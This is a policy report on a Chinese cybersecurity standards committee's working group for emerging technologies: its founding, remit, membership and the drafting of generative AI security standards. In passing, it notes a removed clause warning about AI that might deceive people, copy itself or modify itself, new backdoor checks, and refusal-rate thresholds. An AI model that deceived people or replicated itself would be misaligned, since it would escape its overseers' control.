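# TC260's Special Working Group on Emerging Technology Security Standards: Founding, Remit and Membership

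## How TC260 is organised and why it created the group

The Special Working Group on Emerging Technology Security Standards (SWG-ETS) belongs to TC260, the Chinese national committee that writes standards for cybersecurity, data security and personal information protection. TC260 created the group sometime between November 2023 and June 2024. The group covers security standards for artificial intelligence, quantum computing, blockchain, cloud computing and other new technologies. It ran the committee's work on AI security until TC260 created a separate working group for that subject in March 2026.

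A standard here is a document that sets out in technical detail what a product, service or organisation should do. Chinese regulators rely heavily on standards. Commenting on TC260's work plan for 2023, SESEC said that China develops cybersecurity standards mainly to support government regulation. SESEC (Seconded European Standardization Expert in China) is a project that the European Commission, the European Free Trade Association and three European standards bodies jointly fund. It follows TC260's meetings, and much of the English-language record of the group's founding comes from its notes.

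### The committee and the bodies above it

TC260 is one of many technical committees under the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the national standards body, which also represents China in ISO and IEC. SESEC's *Chinese Standardization System* explains that, for recommended national standards, SAC plans, approves, numbers and publishes, while the committees draft the text, call for comments and carry out the technical review. For example, in a batch of projects from July 2025, SAC authorised work on nine recommended cybersecurity standards, and TC260's secretariat announced the plan on 15 July. The deadline was 1 November 2026, according to *National Standardisation Administration issued plan for recommended national standards*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of digital regulation. TC260 oversees the projects, and several of its working groups do the work.

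SAC supplies the procedure, but the direction seems to come largely from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, whose review companies must pass before they can offer a generative AI product to the public. According to SESEC (2024), CAC, SAC and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology formally lead TC260 together. The personnel suggest that CAC has more than an equal share of the influence, since some of the officials who oversee the regulations also lead the committee that fills in their technical detail. In December 2024 the chairman of TC260 was Wang Jingtao, who was also a vice-administrator of CAC. A year earlier, Gao Lin, the head of CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, was one of the committee's deputy directors. The agenda that SESEC (2026) published for TC260's March 2026 meeting listed Wang, still at CAC, as a speaker at the opening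 session.

TC260's secretariat is the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a public institution under the industry ministry. CESI also hosts the secretariats of about 40 national committees and subcommittees, and it supports CAC on cybersecurity policy and its own ministry on electronics and IT. One of those committees is TC28/SC42, set up in 2020 to cover AI standards in general. China therefore already had a committee for AI standards when TC260 created SWG-ETS, and TC260's basis for working on AI is security.

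The working groups sit below the secretariat, and each covers its own field. They discuss proposals and drafts at a "Standards Week", which TC260 has held twice a year since 2017. More than 900 experts attended the one in Haikou in December 2024, where seven working groups reviewed nearly a hundred projects and proposals.

### A new name, and a word with two meanings

TC260 has changed its name from the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee to the National Cybersecurity Standardization Technical Committee, but kept its number. SESEC used the old name in its account of a meeting in early November 2023, while SESEC's *China Approved 17 Cybersecurity Standard Projects* uses "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name when it reports a notice of 19 February 2024. The change therefore probably happened in the winter of 2023–24, though neither account gives an official date.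 SESEC used the old name again in its report of December 2024, so the name isn't a reliable way to date an English-language document. Titles of standards have changed similarly, from "Information security technology" at the start of a 2019 title to "Cybersecurity technology" at the start of one from 2026.

The word *anquan* (安全), which appears in the Chinese names of both the committee and SWG-ETS, is hard to translate because it means both "safety" and "security". *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes, often translates it as "safety/security" to avoid choosing. A TC260 document from February 2024 is titled "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service" in one English version and "Basic Safety Requirements" in a translation by the Center for Security and Emerging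 Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its tests cover bias, privacy violations, copyright infringement and political control over what a model writes. Few English speakers would describe all of these as "security" or the last as "safety".

The ambiguity can also hide a difference in aims. Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese AI policy whom *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites, has argued that when the Communist Party speaks of AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", it has historically meant mainly national security and sovereign control over the technology, with less concern for whether the systems themselves behave safely. A standard with *anquan* in its title may deal with either, so readers need to check the text to find out which.

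### Four kinds of document

TC260's output comes in several forms, with different legal weight:

- A GB standard is a mandatory national standard, such as GB 46864-2025, which sets technical requirements for wiping information from electronic products.
- A GB/T standard is a recommended national standard, formally voluntary, such as GB/T 47020-2026 on the data format for a software bill of materials (a list of the components in a program).
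- A practice guide is guidance that TC260 issues itself, with a code that begins TC260-PG, and it is not a national standard.
- A TC260 technical document contains requirements that the committee issues under its own number, such as TC260-003, again outside the national series.

The first two examples come from SESEC's *Annex 3 SACTC260 Standards List* (2026). On 21 October 2024, TC260 adopted separate rules for drafting and managing practice guides. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted TC260 cybersecurity standards practice guidelines*, the guides cover cybersecurity laws, policies, standards and current issues.

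TC260 also develops some of its own documents into proposed national standards. In March 2026 the secretariat released a draft practice guide on the security of consumer internet-connected cameras, as the basis for testing under a planned labelling scheme. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) describes how, weeks later, one of the working groups considered a proposal for a national standard based on that guide. Similarly, the requirements for generative AI were issued as a technical document in February 2024 and became a draft national standard in May. TC260 probably issues its own documents first because doing so is faster. A national standard needs SAC's approval and a place in its plan, which TC260's own documents do not, and the nine projects of July 2025 had 16 months to run.

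### From Wuhan to Nanchang

About 800 people attended TC260's second Standards Week of 2023, held in Wuhan from 1 to 4 November. Six working groups met. Five covered cryptography, authentication, security assessment, communication security and security management, and the sixth was the special working group on big data security (SWG-BDS). SESEC's account lists no group for emerging technologies.

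By the next Standards Week, held in Nanchang from 12 to 15 June 2024, TC260 had moved the work of SWG-BDS into a new working group, WG8, for data security and the protection of personal information. It had also established SWG-ETS. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 Cybersecurity Standard Week in 2024* records these changes. Both new groups met in Haikou that December.

| Working group | Met in Wuhan, November 2023 | Met in Haikou, December 2024 |
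|---|---|---|
| Cryptography (WG3) | Yes | Yes |
| Authentication and authorisation (WG4) | Yes | Yes |
| Security assessment (WG5) | Yes | Yes |
| Communication security (WG6) | Yes | Yes |
| Security management (WG7) | Yes | Yes |
| Big data security (SWG-BDS) | Yes | No |
| Data security (WG8) | No | Yes |
| Emerging technologies (SWG-ETS) | No | Yes |

TC260 therefore founded SWG-ETS between the meetings of November 2023 and June 2024. SESEC gives no exact date, and its wording leaves open whether TC260 announced the group in Nanchang or had set it up earlier in the spring. The group's absence from the Wuhan programme does not quite prove that it did not exist yet, since a new group can wait months for its first meeting, but nothing in the record points to an earlier date. SESEC's later presentation, *China’s Standardization in the Digital Sector* (2025), with data as of February 2025,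 lists WG8 and SWG-ETS as "newly established", although both were at least eight months old by then.

WG8 took over the work of SWG-BDS, so SWG-ETS was not that group's successor, even though both have "special" in their names. SESEC states that the work moved to WG8, and later lists of groups omit SWG-BDS, but SESEC does not say whether TC260 formally dissolved it. WG8's field is broader, because big data is one kind of technology, while WG8 covers all data security and explicitly includes personal information. At Nanchang, WG8 was already sorting every standard in that field into three levels. The lowest level holds the standards that directly support legal obligations, and the other two set higher requirements. WG8 was also drafting general requirements for protecting data according to how sensitive they are.

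SESEC's note from Nanchang describes the group's remit as the standardisation of emerging technologies, "including artificial intelligence, quantum computing, blockchain, and cloud computing", and adds that the work will build on instructions in national policy or legislation. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, which cites TC260's own page on its structure, lists the same four technologies and then "other new technologies and application areas", which leaves the group room to take up almost anything. The group's Chinese name uses "new technology" (*xin jishu*); "emerging" would need one more character. The translator inferred "emerging" from the letter E in the abbreviation, which is reasonable because SESEC also uses the word.

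Neither SESEC nor *Chinese AISI Counterparts* explains what makes a working group "special". TC260 used the term for SWG-BDS and SWG-ETS, which each covered a type of technology, whereas the numbered groups of 2023 each covered a security function such as encryption or authentication. The term may also indicate that TC260 expects to revise the arrangement, since big data moved to a numbered group in 2024 and AI did the same in 2026. Two cases are limited evidence, though, and the second had not happened when TC260 chose the name.

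### Why TC260 wanted such a group

SESEC's accounts include no statement from TC260 on why it created the group. The closest is Gao Lin's speech in Nanchang, which called for faster standardisation of emerging technology and for standards that give legislation more support. Both aims fit the new group, but they do not explain why the existing groups were not enough. The dates and the remit suggest that no existing group clearly covered technologies that cut across several of them, and that the new rules on generative AI made it urgent to fill this gap.

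Those rules are CAC's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, of August 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls them China's first comprehensive regulation of generative AI systems open to the public, and notes that they require evaluations before deployment. Standards are then needed to specify what an evaluation checks. By June 2024 TC260 had three national standards on generative AI in progress, covering the services themselves, data labelling by annotators, and the data used in pre-training and fine-tuning. Six months later, at Haikou, SESEC found that several of the standards under discussion aligned directly with the Interim Measures.

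This is good evidence that CAC needed standards, but weaker evidence that TC260 needed a new group to write them. The committee issued its technical document on generative AI services in February 2024, perhaps before SWG-ETS existed, so it could evidently produce such a text at short notice. Rules about generative AI also do not explain why the group's remit includes quantum computing and blockchain.

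The committee was already paying attention to AI. CESI published a white paper on AI safety standardisation in May 2023, three months before the Interim Measures took effect. At the Wuhan meeting that November, SESEC reports, all the sessions focused on standards for AI security. Zhao Zeliang, then the director of TC260, asked for more research on the theoretical foundations, training mechanisms and application models of AI and large language models, and for quick work on security assessments and standards for AI-generated code. Gao Lin went through the Interim Measures and China's Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Initiative. SESEC mentions no proposal for a new group in either speech, but none of the committee's six groups was dedicated to AI security.

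TC260 divided its work in a way that made emerging technologies awkward to handle. In 2023, questions about a large language model's training data would have gone to the big data group, questions about who may use it to the authentication group, questions about testing it to the assessment group, and questions about running it to the security management group. TC28/SC42, the AI committee, was no substitute. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* found that its work dealt more with general development and applications than with the safety of advanced systems. Quantum computing also spans more than one group, since it threatens existing encryption and needs tests for its own products. The four technologies in the remit have little in common technically, but each touches several of the old groups, so the lack of a single responsible group explains the remit better than the generative AI rules do.

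The new group brought together only part of this work, because TC260's older groups went on handling new technologies that affected their own standards. In Nanchang, both SWG-ETS and WG5, the assessment group, discussed quantum standards. Two international standards on quantum key distribution, a method of sharing encryption keys, were being considered for adoption as identical Chinese standards, and one of them covers evaluation and testing, which is WG5's usual work. In Haikou, WG5 also discussed revising the standards behind the Cybersecurity Graded Protection Scheme, which sorts information systems into grades of protection, to cover edge computing, big data systems and generative AI.

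## What the group covered: its AI programme of 2025 and other technologies

In 2025 SWG-ETS seems to have worked mainly on AI. It reported on its AI programme at TC260's second Standards Week of the year, from 15 to 18 September. SESEC's *China’s Standardization of Artificial Intelligence Security* (2025) describes SWG-ETS as the group responsible for AI within TC260 and lists 38 published standards, guides and ongoing projects. There is far less evidence of work on the other technologies in the group's remit.

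### Two ways of sorting AI standards

TC260 had set out a plan for its AI standards at the start of the year. According to SESEC (2025), it invited comments from 26 January to 21 February on a draft "AI Security Standards System". MLex's *China releases draft AI security-standards framework for public consultation* (2025) lists the plan's five parts, which TC260 still used in September:

- Foundational standards give the others a common basis, such as a shared vocabulary.
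- Safety management standards deal with governance.
- Key technology standards protect the critical technologies inside AI systems.
- Testing and evaluation standards cover how to check a system.
- Product and application standards apply to particular products and uses.

These parts group standards by purpose. An annex to the draft also matched the standards to the risks in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the committee released in September 2024 with CAC's endorsement. The Framework lists the risks of AI and measures that could reduce them, but is not itself a standard. Version 1.0 listed three types of risk intrinsic to the technology (in models and algorithms, in data, and in systems) and four that came from its application (network, physical, cognitive and ethical).

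TC260 published version 2.0 in September 2025, around the time of the meeting. The main change to the categories is a new one, "application-derived risks", for non-technical harms from the use of AI. SESEC gives disrupted employment and excessive emotional dependence on AI as examples. Version 1.0 had grouped these harms with technical problems under application risks. SESEC expects TC260's standards work to move gradually to the new structure, and its own tables of the group's programme already follow it, with an extra category for foundational standards.

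A project on robustness shows how the two systems differ. The programme included a standard on methods for evaluating and improving robustness, which is a model's ability to work properly when its inputs are noisy, unusual or deliberately altered. In the five-part system, this standard would probably belong under testing and evaluation. In Framework 2.0 it belongs under intrinsic risks, presumably because the weakness is in the model itself, whatever product uses it. A companion project on interpretability, meaning how well people can understand why a system produced a given output, is in the same category.

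### What the programme contained

The entries in SESEC's tables add up as follows. "Other projects" are mostly planned national standards.

| Category under Framework 2.0 | Published standards | Published practice guides | Draft practice guides | Other projects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational and general | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Intrinsic risks | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Application risks | 1 | 1 | 6 | 14 | 22 |
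| Application-derived risks | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 2 | 8 | 23 | 38 |

Two of the published documents, a 2021 guide on the ethical risks of AI and a 2023 standard on assessing machine learning algorithms, are older than the group. The programme therefore covers the field SWG-ETS was responsible for, including work the group did not do itself.

Only one of the five published standards, GB 45438-2025, is mandatory. It sets out how to label AI-generated content. TC260 published it in February 2025, and a month later CAC and three other government bodies issued the regulation it supports. The standard took effect that September. The other four, including the one on generative AI services, are recommended standards.

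The tables leave out some of TC260's AI work. SESEC writes that the committee had published six practice guides to help companies with the labelling rules and was developing 11 more, eight of them for particular uses such as intelligent search and voice-based customer service. Almost none of these appear in the tables. In early 2025, SESEC counted 12 recommended standards on AI security that TC260 had already published, but the September tables contain only four. SESEC does not explain the difference, but the earlier count may have used a broader definition of AI security.

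On the other hand, the 23 "other projects" make the programme look more advanced than it was. Only one had an official project code in September, and SESEC notes that the rest were new projects still waiting for theirs. Two SESEC lists from seven months later, *National Standards Projects under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026) and *Published National Standards Under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026), show that one project, a security framework for AI computing platforms, had become GB/T 45958-2025. Two more had codes and were being drafted: a method for grading the security of AI applications, and a guide on AI and minors. The other 20 are on neither list, including the project that had a code in September. That project was on "deep synthesis", the Chinese regulatory term for using AI to generate or alter text, images, audio and video.

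The September programme was mostly a plan, but TC260 had not necessarily dropped these projects. A standard for AI services that write code, for example, came up again as a new proposal in March 2026. Some projects may have changed title, and others may still have needed approval from SAC.

The draft practice guides could move faster because TC260 can issue them without SAC. One was a technical specification for the security of AI accelerator chips, the processors that do most of the calculation when a company trains or runs a model. SESEC gives the specification's title but doesn't describe its content. It is listed under supply chain safety, where the only other entry is a project on the software frameworks for training and running models. The group's programme thus extended beyond the chatbots and other services that CAC's rules address to include hardware.

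Embodied AI acts through a physical body, such as a robot's. The tables list the project on basic security specifications for embodied AI services under application-derived risks, along with projects on intelligent driving and on minors. This is surprising because a robot that injures someone when its software fails is a technical problem, and version 1.0 listed "physical security" as an application risk. TC260 may have been thinking of wider effects on society, or it may not have settled how to use the new categories. Either way, an entry's category is a poor guide to what the standard will require.

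### The boundary with data security and with general AI standards

Training data could have belonged to either of the two groups that TC260 set up in 2024, to SWG-ETS because it goes into AI models or to WG8 because it is data. Two standards published in April 2025 could therefore have fallen to either group. GB/T 45652-2025 covers the data for pre-training and fine-tuning generative models, and GB/T 45674-2025 covers data annotation, the work of labelling or writing examples for a model to learn from.

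SWG-ETS was probably responsible for the two standards. Both were part of its September 2025 programme, under "training safety". Neither appears in the long lists of data security and personal information standards that SESEC compiled in February 2025, even though those lists include unfinished projects. Their titles begin with "Cybersecurity technology", whereas every title on SESEC's March 2026 agenda for WG8 begins with "Data security technology". On the same agenda, the translation of GB/T 45652-2025 was a task for WG9, the new AI group. This doesn't show which group ran the drafting in 2024, but by 2025 TC260 was clearly treating the two standards as AI work.

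The drafting may have begun in the old big data group, SWG-BDS. TC260's *人工智能安全标准化白皮书（2023版）* (2023), a white paper on AI security standardisation from May 2023, has that group's name on its cover. Its introduction credits the group with a series of AI security standards projects and mentions a 2019 edition. So TC260 had a group working on AI before it created SWG-ETS, though under the heading of big data. SWG-ETS, rather than WG8, looks like the successor to SWG-BDS for AI, and TC260 probably split the old group's work between the two new ones.

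The content of the standards also helps to explain the choice. The table of contents of SAMR's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), the final text from China's market regulator, lists chapters on annotation platforms and tools, annotation rules, and annotator training and management. CSET's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety*, a translation of the earlier draft, notes that the draft's idea of safety includes preventing disinformation and censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. These concerns are about what a model will produce, whereas WG8's standards deal mostly with what may happen to the data, such as leaks, unlawful transfers abroad or the misuse of personal details.

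TC260 did not apply this division strictly. The SWG-ETS programme included a draft guide on protecting personal information in AI, which would have suited WG8 just as well. A standard on automated decisions based on personal information, GB/T 45392-2025, was on SESEC's personal information list but not in the SWG-ETS programme, even though such decisions depend on algorithms. In March 2026 WG8 took up two proposals about AI, one of them on AI users' personal information.

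The other boundary was with TC28/SC42, the general AI committee. SC42 has a much larger AI operation than TC260, with 27 working groups and 602 member companies in July 2025, according to SESEC's *Report on the SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). It deals mainly with how AI systems are built, how well they perform and how they work together, so the same product can need both an SC42 standard and a TC260 security standard. For machines sold with a large model already installed, SC42 was writing the technical requirements and TC260 a guide to basic security. SC42 had also published a standard on common interfaces for AI chips. The two committees' work is closest on trustworthiness, where SC42 had a project on evaluating the alignment of large language models, which many people would count as AI safety.

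### Quantum, blockchain and the rest

SWG-ETS's remit also names quantum computing, blockchain and cloud computing, but TC260's other groups could claim projects on any of these. SESEC gives their subjects, which in practice mean roughly the following:

- WG3 covers cryptography, including encryption and digital signatures.
- WG4 covers authentication and authorisation, that is, how a system checks who users are and what they may do.
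- WG5 covers security assessment, such as the requirements and tests for a planned security label on consumer cameras.
- WG6 covers the security of communication networks and equipment.
- WG7 covers security management, or how organisations run their systems securely.

Even these fields do not have clear boundaries. In March 2026 WG7 considered a proposal on the security of autonomous vehicle services, a subject close to that of the intelligent driving project in SWG-ETS's programme six months earlier.

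A technology's importance to TC260 is therefore weak evidence that SWG-ETS handled it. In February 2025 SESEC listed AI, big data, the Internet of Things, blockchain and quantum communication as the committee's priorities among new technologies. Big data had by then gone to WG8, so the list describes the whole committee. SESEC's April 2026 list of 84 ongoing projects does not include their working groups. For each technology, the table shows the projects whose titles mention it and the evidence connecting it to SWG-ETS.

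| Technology | In SWG-ETS's stated remit | Ongoing projects, April 2026 | Evidence of SWG-ETS's involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Yes | 2 | Its 2025 programme |
| Quantum | Yes | 2 | Discussion in Nanchang, 2024 |
| Blockchain | Yes | 2 | Remit only |
| Cloud computing | Yes | 4 | Remit only |
| Internet of Things | Not by name | 2 | None |
| 6G and satellite networks | Not by name | 0 | None |

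There is better evidence that the group covered quantum technology than any other field outside AI, though WG5 also took part in the Nanchang discussion. The two ongoing projects, on requirements and test methods for quantum key distribution, had reached the approval stage by April 2026, but WG5 may well have been in charge of them.

TC260 was working on blockchain long before it had a group for emerging technologies. Digital Policy Alert's *Information Security Technology Blockchain Technology Security Framework* records that consultation on a security framework closed on 30 September 2021. That framework and a specification for blockchain information services became national standards in 2023. Two current projects were open for public comment in April 2026. One covers consensus mechanisms, the procedures by which the computers in a blockchain agree on its contents, and the other is a guide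 to securing blockchain systems. SWG-ETS probably handles both, since they fit its remit better than that of any other group, though SESEC does not confirm this.

The cloud projects are harder to assign to a group. Two of the four concern government cloud platforms, which could equally fall to WG5 or WG7, and TC260 has published cloud security standards for years. For the Internet of Things, there is a general security model and a standard on sensing devices, again with no group named. The committee's only work on 6G and satellite networks is two technical reports, which the secretariat released in March 2026 along with three on AI. SESEC's agenda attributes all five to the secretariat. Network projects would fit WG6, the communication group, at least as well as SWG-ETS.

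Most of what is publicly known about SWG-ETS concerns AI, which probably dominated its work in 2025 too. But the imbalance may be smaller than it looks. SESEC's detailed account of the group's work covers only AI, so projects on other subjects could easily have gone unreported. The formal list of April 2026 had no more projects on AI than on blockchain, and fewer than on cloud computing.

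## Who belongs to the group and how a document is drafted: the generative AI requirements

According to SESEC, SWG-ETS had 145 member organisations in February 2025, 135 Chinese and 10 foreign. WG5 and WG8 each had nearly three times as many. The last column is calculated from SESEC's figures.

| Working group | Chinese | Foreign | Total | Foreign share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WG3 (cryptography) | 109 | 3 | 112 | 2.7% |
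| WG4 (authentication) | 135 | 10 | 145 | 6.9% |
| WG5 (security assessment) | 371 | 38 | 409 | 9.3% |
| WG6 (communication security) | 107 | 14 | 121 | 11.6% |
| WG7 (security management) | 308 | 27 | 335 | 8.1% |
| WG8 (data security) | 400 | 29 | 429 | 6.8% |
| SWG-ETS | 135 | 10 | 145 | 6.9% |

SWG-ETS and WG4 are listed with the same number of Chinese members and the same number of foreign members. That would be an unlikely coincidence, so one of the rows may be a copying error. If the SWG-ETS row is wrong, the group's real size is unknown. The listed total of 145 is at least plausible for a new group, since WG9 had 89 members when it first met in spring 2026.

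### Joining and leading the group

The best evidence on admission comes from WG9. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership* (2026) summarises the call for members that TC260 opened on 20 March 2026. An applicant had to:

- be a company, university, research institute or other body with legal personality and a Chinese registration;
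- accept and follow TC260's articles of association and its rules for working groups;
- do work related to the group's technical field.

The articles and the working group rules apply across the committee, so SWG-ETS probably admits members on much the same terms. If so, individuals cannot join in their own right, and a foreign company needs a subsidiary in China. The ten "foreign" members are then probably Chinese subsidiaries, like Microsoft (China) and Siemens (China), which SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) lists among the members of WG9.

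The leadership of SWG-ETS does not seem to be public. SESEC names the chairs of WG9 and of a study group on international standards, both new in spring 2026, but no chair, deputy chair or lead institution for SWG-ETS. The closest substitute is the list of drafting organisations in a standard's foreword, which shows who worked on that text. This is weaker evidence of who runs the group, or even of who belongs to it.

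### The technical document of February 2024

TC260 wrote its security requirements for generative AI services twice, first as a technical document and then as a national standard. A preliminary draft came out in October 2023, according to CSET's introduction to its translation of the later text. The Interim Measures had taken effect two months earlier. The finished document, TC260-003, is dated 29 February 2024. TC260 officially released it on 4 March, according to SESEC's *China Issued the Technical Document on Basic Security Requirements*.

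The foreword of TC260's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024) lists 35 drafting organisations. CESI comes first, followed by the national computer emergency response centre (CNCERT). The others include Tsinghua and Fudan universities, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and many of the companies that would have to meet the requirements, such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Zhipu and MiniMax. The foreword mentions no working group. CESI's position suggests that the secretariat led the work, perhaps with SWG-BDS, which had handled earlier AI projects. The earliest sign of SWG-ETS dates from after the drafting began, so the document should not be credited to that group.

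The requirements rest on an annex of 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the state, and nine concern discrimination. Another 12 cover commercial violations and harm to other people's rights, including copyright and privacy. The last two apply to services in sensitive fields such as medicine, where an answer may be inaccurate or simply useless. A provider checks for these risks at several points:

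- **Sources of training data.** The provider checks each source before collecting from it and again afterwards. It may not use a source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful.
- **The training data as a whole.** People inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96% must be free of the risks. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and there the minimum is 98%.
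- **Answers.** The provider puts at least 1,000 questions to the model from a bank that should hold 2,000 or more. At least 90% of the answers must be free of the risks.
- **Refusals.** The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and at most 5% of a sample that it ought to answer.

The questions a model should answer include some on China's political system, history and national heroes, so a provider can't pass by making its model refuse every political question.

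TC260-003 had more practical force than its status as a technical document suggests. Under its general provisions, a company that filed a generative AI service with the regulator had to assess the service against the document and submit a report. Three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, had to sign it. The result could be "partly compliant" if the company explained each failure. A company could also use a different safeguard if it proved that the effect was the same. The document does not specify whether a partly compliant service could still complete its filing.

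### The national standard of April 2025

The national version, GB/T 45654-2025, took longer and went through more steps. Some of them left little public trace.

| Step | Date | Body responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Not stated | TC260 |
| Project approval | Not stated | SAC |
| Drafting | Under way by spring 2024 | Drafting organisations, with CESI first |
| Group vote | No public record | Unknown |
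| Public comment | 23 May to 22 July 2024 | TC260 |
| Revision and review | July 2024 to April 2025 | TC260, probably through SWG-ETS |
| Publication | 25 April 2025, in force from 1 November | SAMR and SAC |

CSET notes that the drafters based the national draft on the technical document of February, and SESEC calls the draft an "upgrade". The secretariat briefed companies on this draft and on the two related standards for training data and data annotation, to recruit them for pilot trials. In the trials, companies would assess themselves against the drafts while a technical support group provided training and answered questions. SESEC dates the briefing to 28 April 2024, but its account also refers to the draft that TC260 published on 23 May. Either SESEC wrote the account some weeks later or the date is wrong.

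CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) dates the draft for comment to 17 May. The comment period ran from 23 May to 22 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation TC260 draft standard Basic Requirements for Security* (2024). Sixty days seems to be the usual length. USITO's *TC260's Seven National Standards for Public Comments* (2026), a notice from an association of American technology companies in China, gives the same period for a batch of drafts that TC260 released on 26 August 2026. Public comment gives companies outside a working group a chance to influence the text.

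SWG-ETS certainly existed by the Nanchang meeting in mid-June 2024, when the comment period was less than half over. The group probably dealt with the comments and later revisions, since it included the finished standard in its programme in September 2025. But this is an inference, as the foreword of SAMR's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025) lists TC260 as both the proposer and the committee in charge, and again names no working group.

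That foreword lists 41 drafting organisations, 24 of which had also worked on the technical document. CESI and CNCERT are still at the top. DeepSeek, Kuaishou, Lenovo and OPPO are among the new names, while Zhipu, Baichuan and SenseTime are no longer listed. Neither list includes a foreign multinational, so if SWG-ETS did have ten foreign members, none of them was an official drafter of its best-known standard.

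The national standard keeps the 31 risks and the main pass marks from the earlier technical document. It is more useful to an assessor because, for nearly every requirement, it sets out what to inspect, what the result should be and when to record a failure. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence* also finds it much more detailed than the 2024 draft, for instance on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has permission. TC260 added checks for backdoors (hidden flaws that an attacker can trigger) and a clause on models that run on the user's own device. That clause may explain why Lenovo and OPPO, which make computers and phones, joined the drafting.

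TC260 also removed several things:

- The technical document told providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for misuse in making malware or biological and chemical weapons. The standard has no such passage.
- Providers that built on another company's foundation model (a general model that can be adapted to many tasks) had to choose one that the developer had filed with the regulator.
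- Providers had to assess the supply chain for their chips and software. CSET had picked out this clause as a notable addition to the draft of October 2023.
- A user who entered illegal or harmful material three times in a row, or five times in a day, faced suspension. Under the standard, providers set and publish their own limits.

Two of these subjects, AI chips and services that use third-party foundation models, reappeared as separate projects in the SWG-ETS programme of September 2025. TC260 may have removed the clauses because it planned fuller documents. But the warning about deception and self-replication has no obvious successor in that programme, and its removal is the most significant loss for readers interested in the risks of advanced AI.

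### Proposals and votes inside a working group

The proposal and the group vote are the least visible steps in the history of the generative AI standard, but the agenda that SESEC published for the March 2026 meetings gives some idea of how they work. It sorts each group's business into new proposals, drafts and drafts for comment. WG8 had two proposals with the same title, on labelling network data, each from a different organisation, so members can apparently compete to lead a standard. WG9 had a standard on AI services that write code under both new proposals and drafts. Unless SESEC listed it twice by mistake, a text can be fairly advanced before it becomes an official project.

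WG9 held its third full meeting of the year on 18 July 2026. Sina's *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026), an article by a news-digest account on the Chinese portal, reports that members discussed six guidance documents on the safe use of AI, then voted on moving them to the public comment stage. The documents cover broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government services. The vote evidently passed, since the headline says the drafts will soon be open for comment, but the article does not give the count or the majority needed. The six are national guidance documents, a different category from TC260's practice guides.

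Under this procedure, the group votes before the public sees the draft. If TC260 followed the same order in 2024, any vote on the generative AI requirements took place before 23 May, when SWG-ETS may not yet have existed. The group may have voted on a later version, but there is no public record of such a vote.

### The shorter route of a practice guide

TC260-PG-202512A is a practice guide on detecting AI-generated content, labelled in its title as the first part, a framework. The 12 in the code is probably a serial number rather than a month, because SESEC already listed the guide as published in September 2025 and gives the code's format as the year, a number and a letter. The A may indicate the version.

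TC260 can issue a practice guide without SAC but can still ask for comments first, as the secretariat did with its guide on consumer cameras. SESEC does not report who drafted the detection guide, whether TC260 consulted on it or whether a group voted. The guide was in SWG-ETS's programme and the group was probably responsible for it, but the secretariat may have done much of the work.

The guide may also be a first step towards a national standard. In spring 2026, about half a year after SESEC listed the guide, WG9 considered a proposal for a "Guide to Detecting AI-Generated Synthetic Content". SESEC does not connect the two documents, but they cover the same subject, and TC260's camera guide was also a first step towards a national standard. If so, companies would get early guidance and a more settled text later, but might have to adjust twice.

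### What TC260's experts complained about

TC260's own experts described several problems with AI security standards at the September 2025 Standards Week, according to a SESEC summary that does not name them. Standards fall behind the technology because there is no mechanism for updating them continuously. Most set out principles but lack criteria that a company could measure itself against, for example on interpretability or anonymising data. Regulators, research institutes and companies have overlapping responsibilities and communicate too little, so they duplicate work. The experts also thought that general standards were too strict for some industries and too loose for others. Many smaller companies ignore the standards or comply only superficially, because most are voluntary and the penalties are unclear.

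The main advantage of practice guides is speed. The generative AI standard took 11 months to go from public draft to publication and another six to take effect. By then, the first draft of the technical document was two years old. By contrast, TC260 already had practice guides out for the labelling rules in the month the mandatory labelling standard took effect. But a new guide does not correct an outdated standard, so companies may have to work with two texts that no longer match.

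The guides partly solve the problem of vague criteria. SESEC describes the labelling guides as step-by-step instructions, which testing bodies can also use as a reference. But the generative AI standard suggests that the type of document is not the main problem. The standard is exact about the share of harmful content in a sample, because people can count that. It only requires providers to take technical measures on accuracy and reliability, and the assessor just checks that the provider's technical plan includes some. A practice guide would be equally vague here until people agreed on a way to measure a chatbot's accuracy.

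TC260 can also write guides for particular uses, as it was doing for the labelling rules. The six documents that WG9 voted on in July 2026 go further in this direction. They cover finance and health, two of the three industries that the experts gave as examples, but not the third, manufacturing. More documents may be welcome in themselves. *Research on the Standardization Development Status, Challenges, and Countermeasures* (Zheng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) reviewed work on generative AI standards in China and abroad and found clearly too few standards for the technology and its applications.

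Guides do not reduce overlapping responsibilities, and could make the duplication worse if several bodies issue their own on the same subject. They also do not fix weak incentives, since formally they have even less force than a recommended standard. Whether a regulator uses a document matters more than its formal status. Companies had to take TC260-003 seriously because they needed an assessment report to file their services. Makers of consumer cameras will have a similar reason to follow the camera guide if they want a label under CAC's planned scheme.

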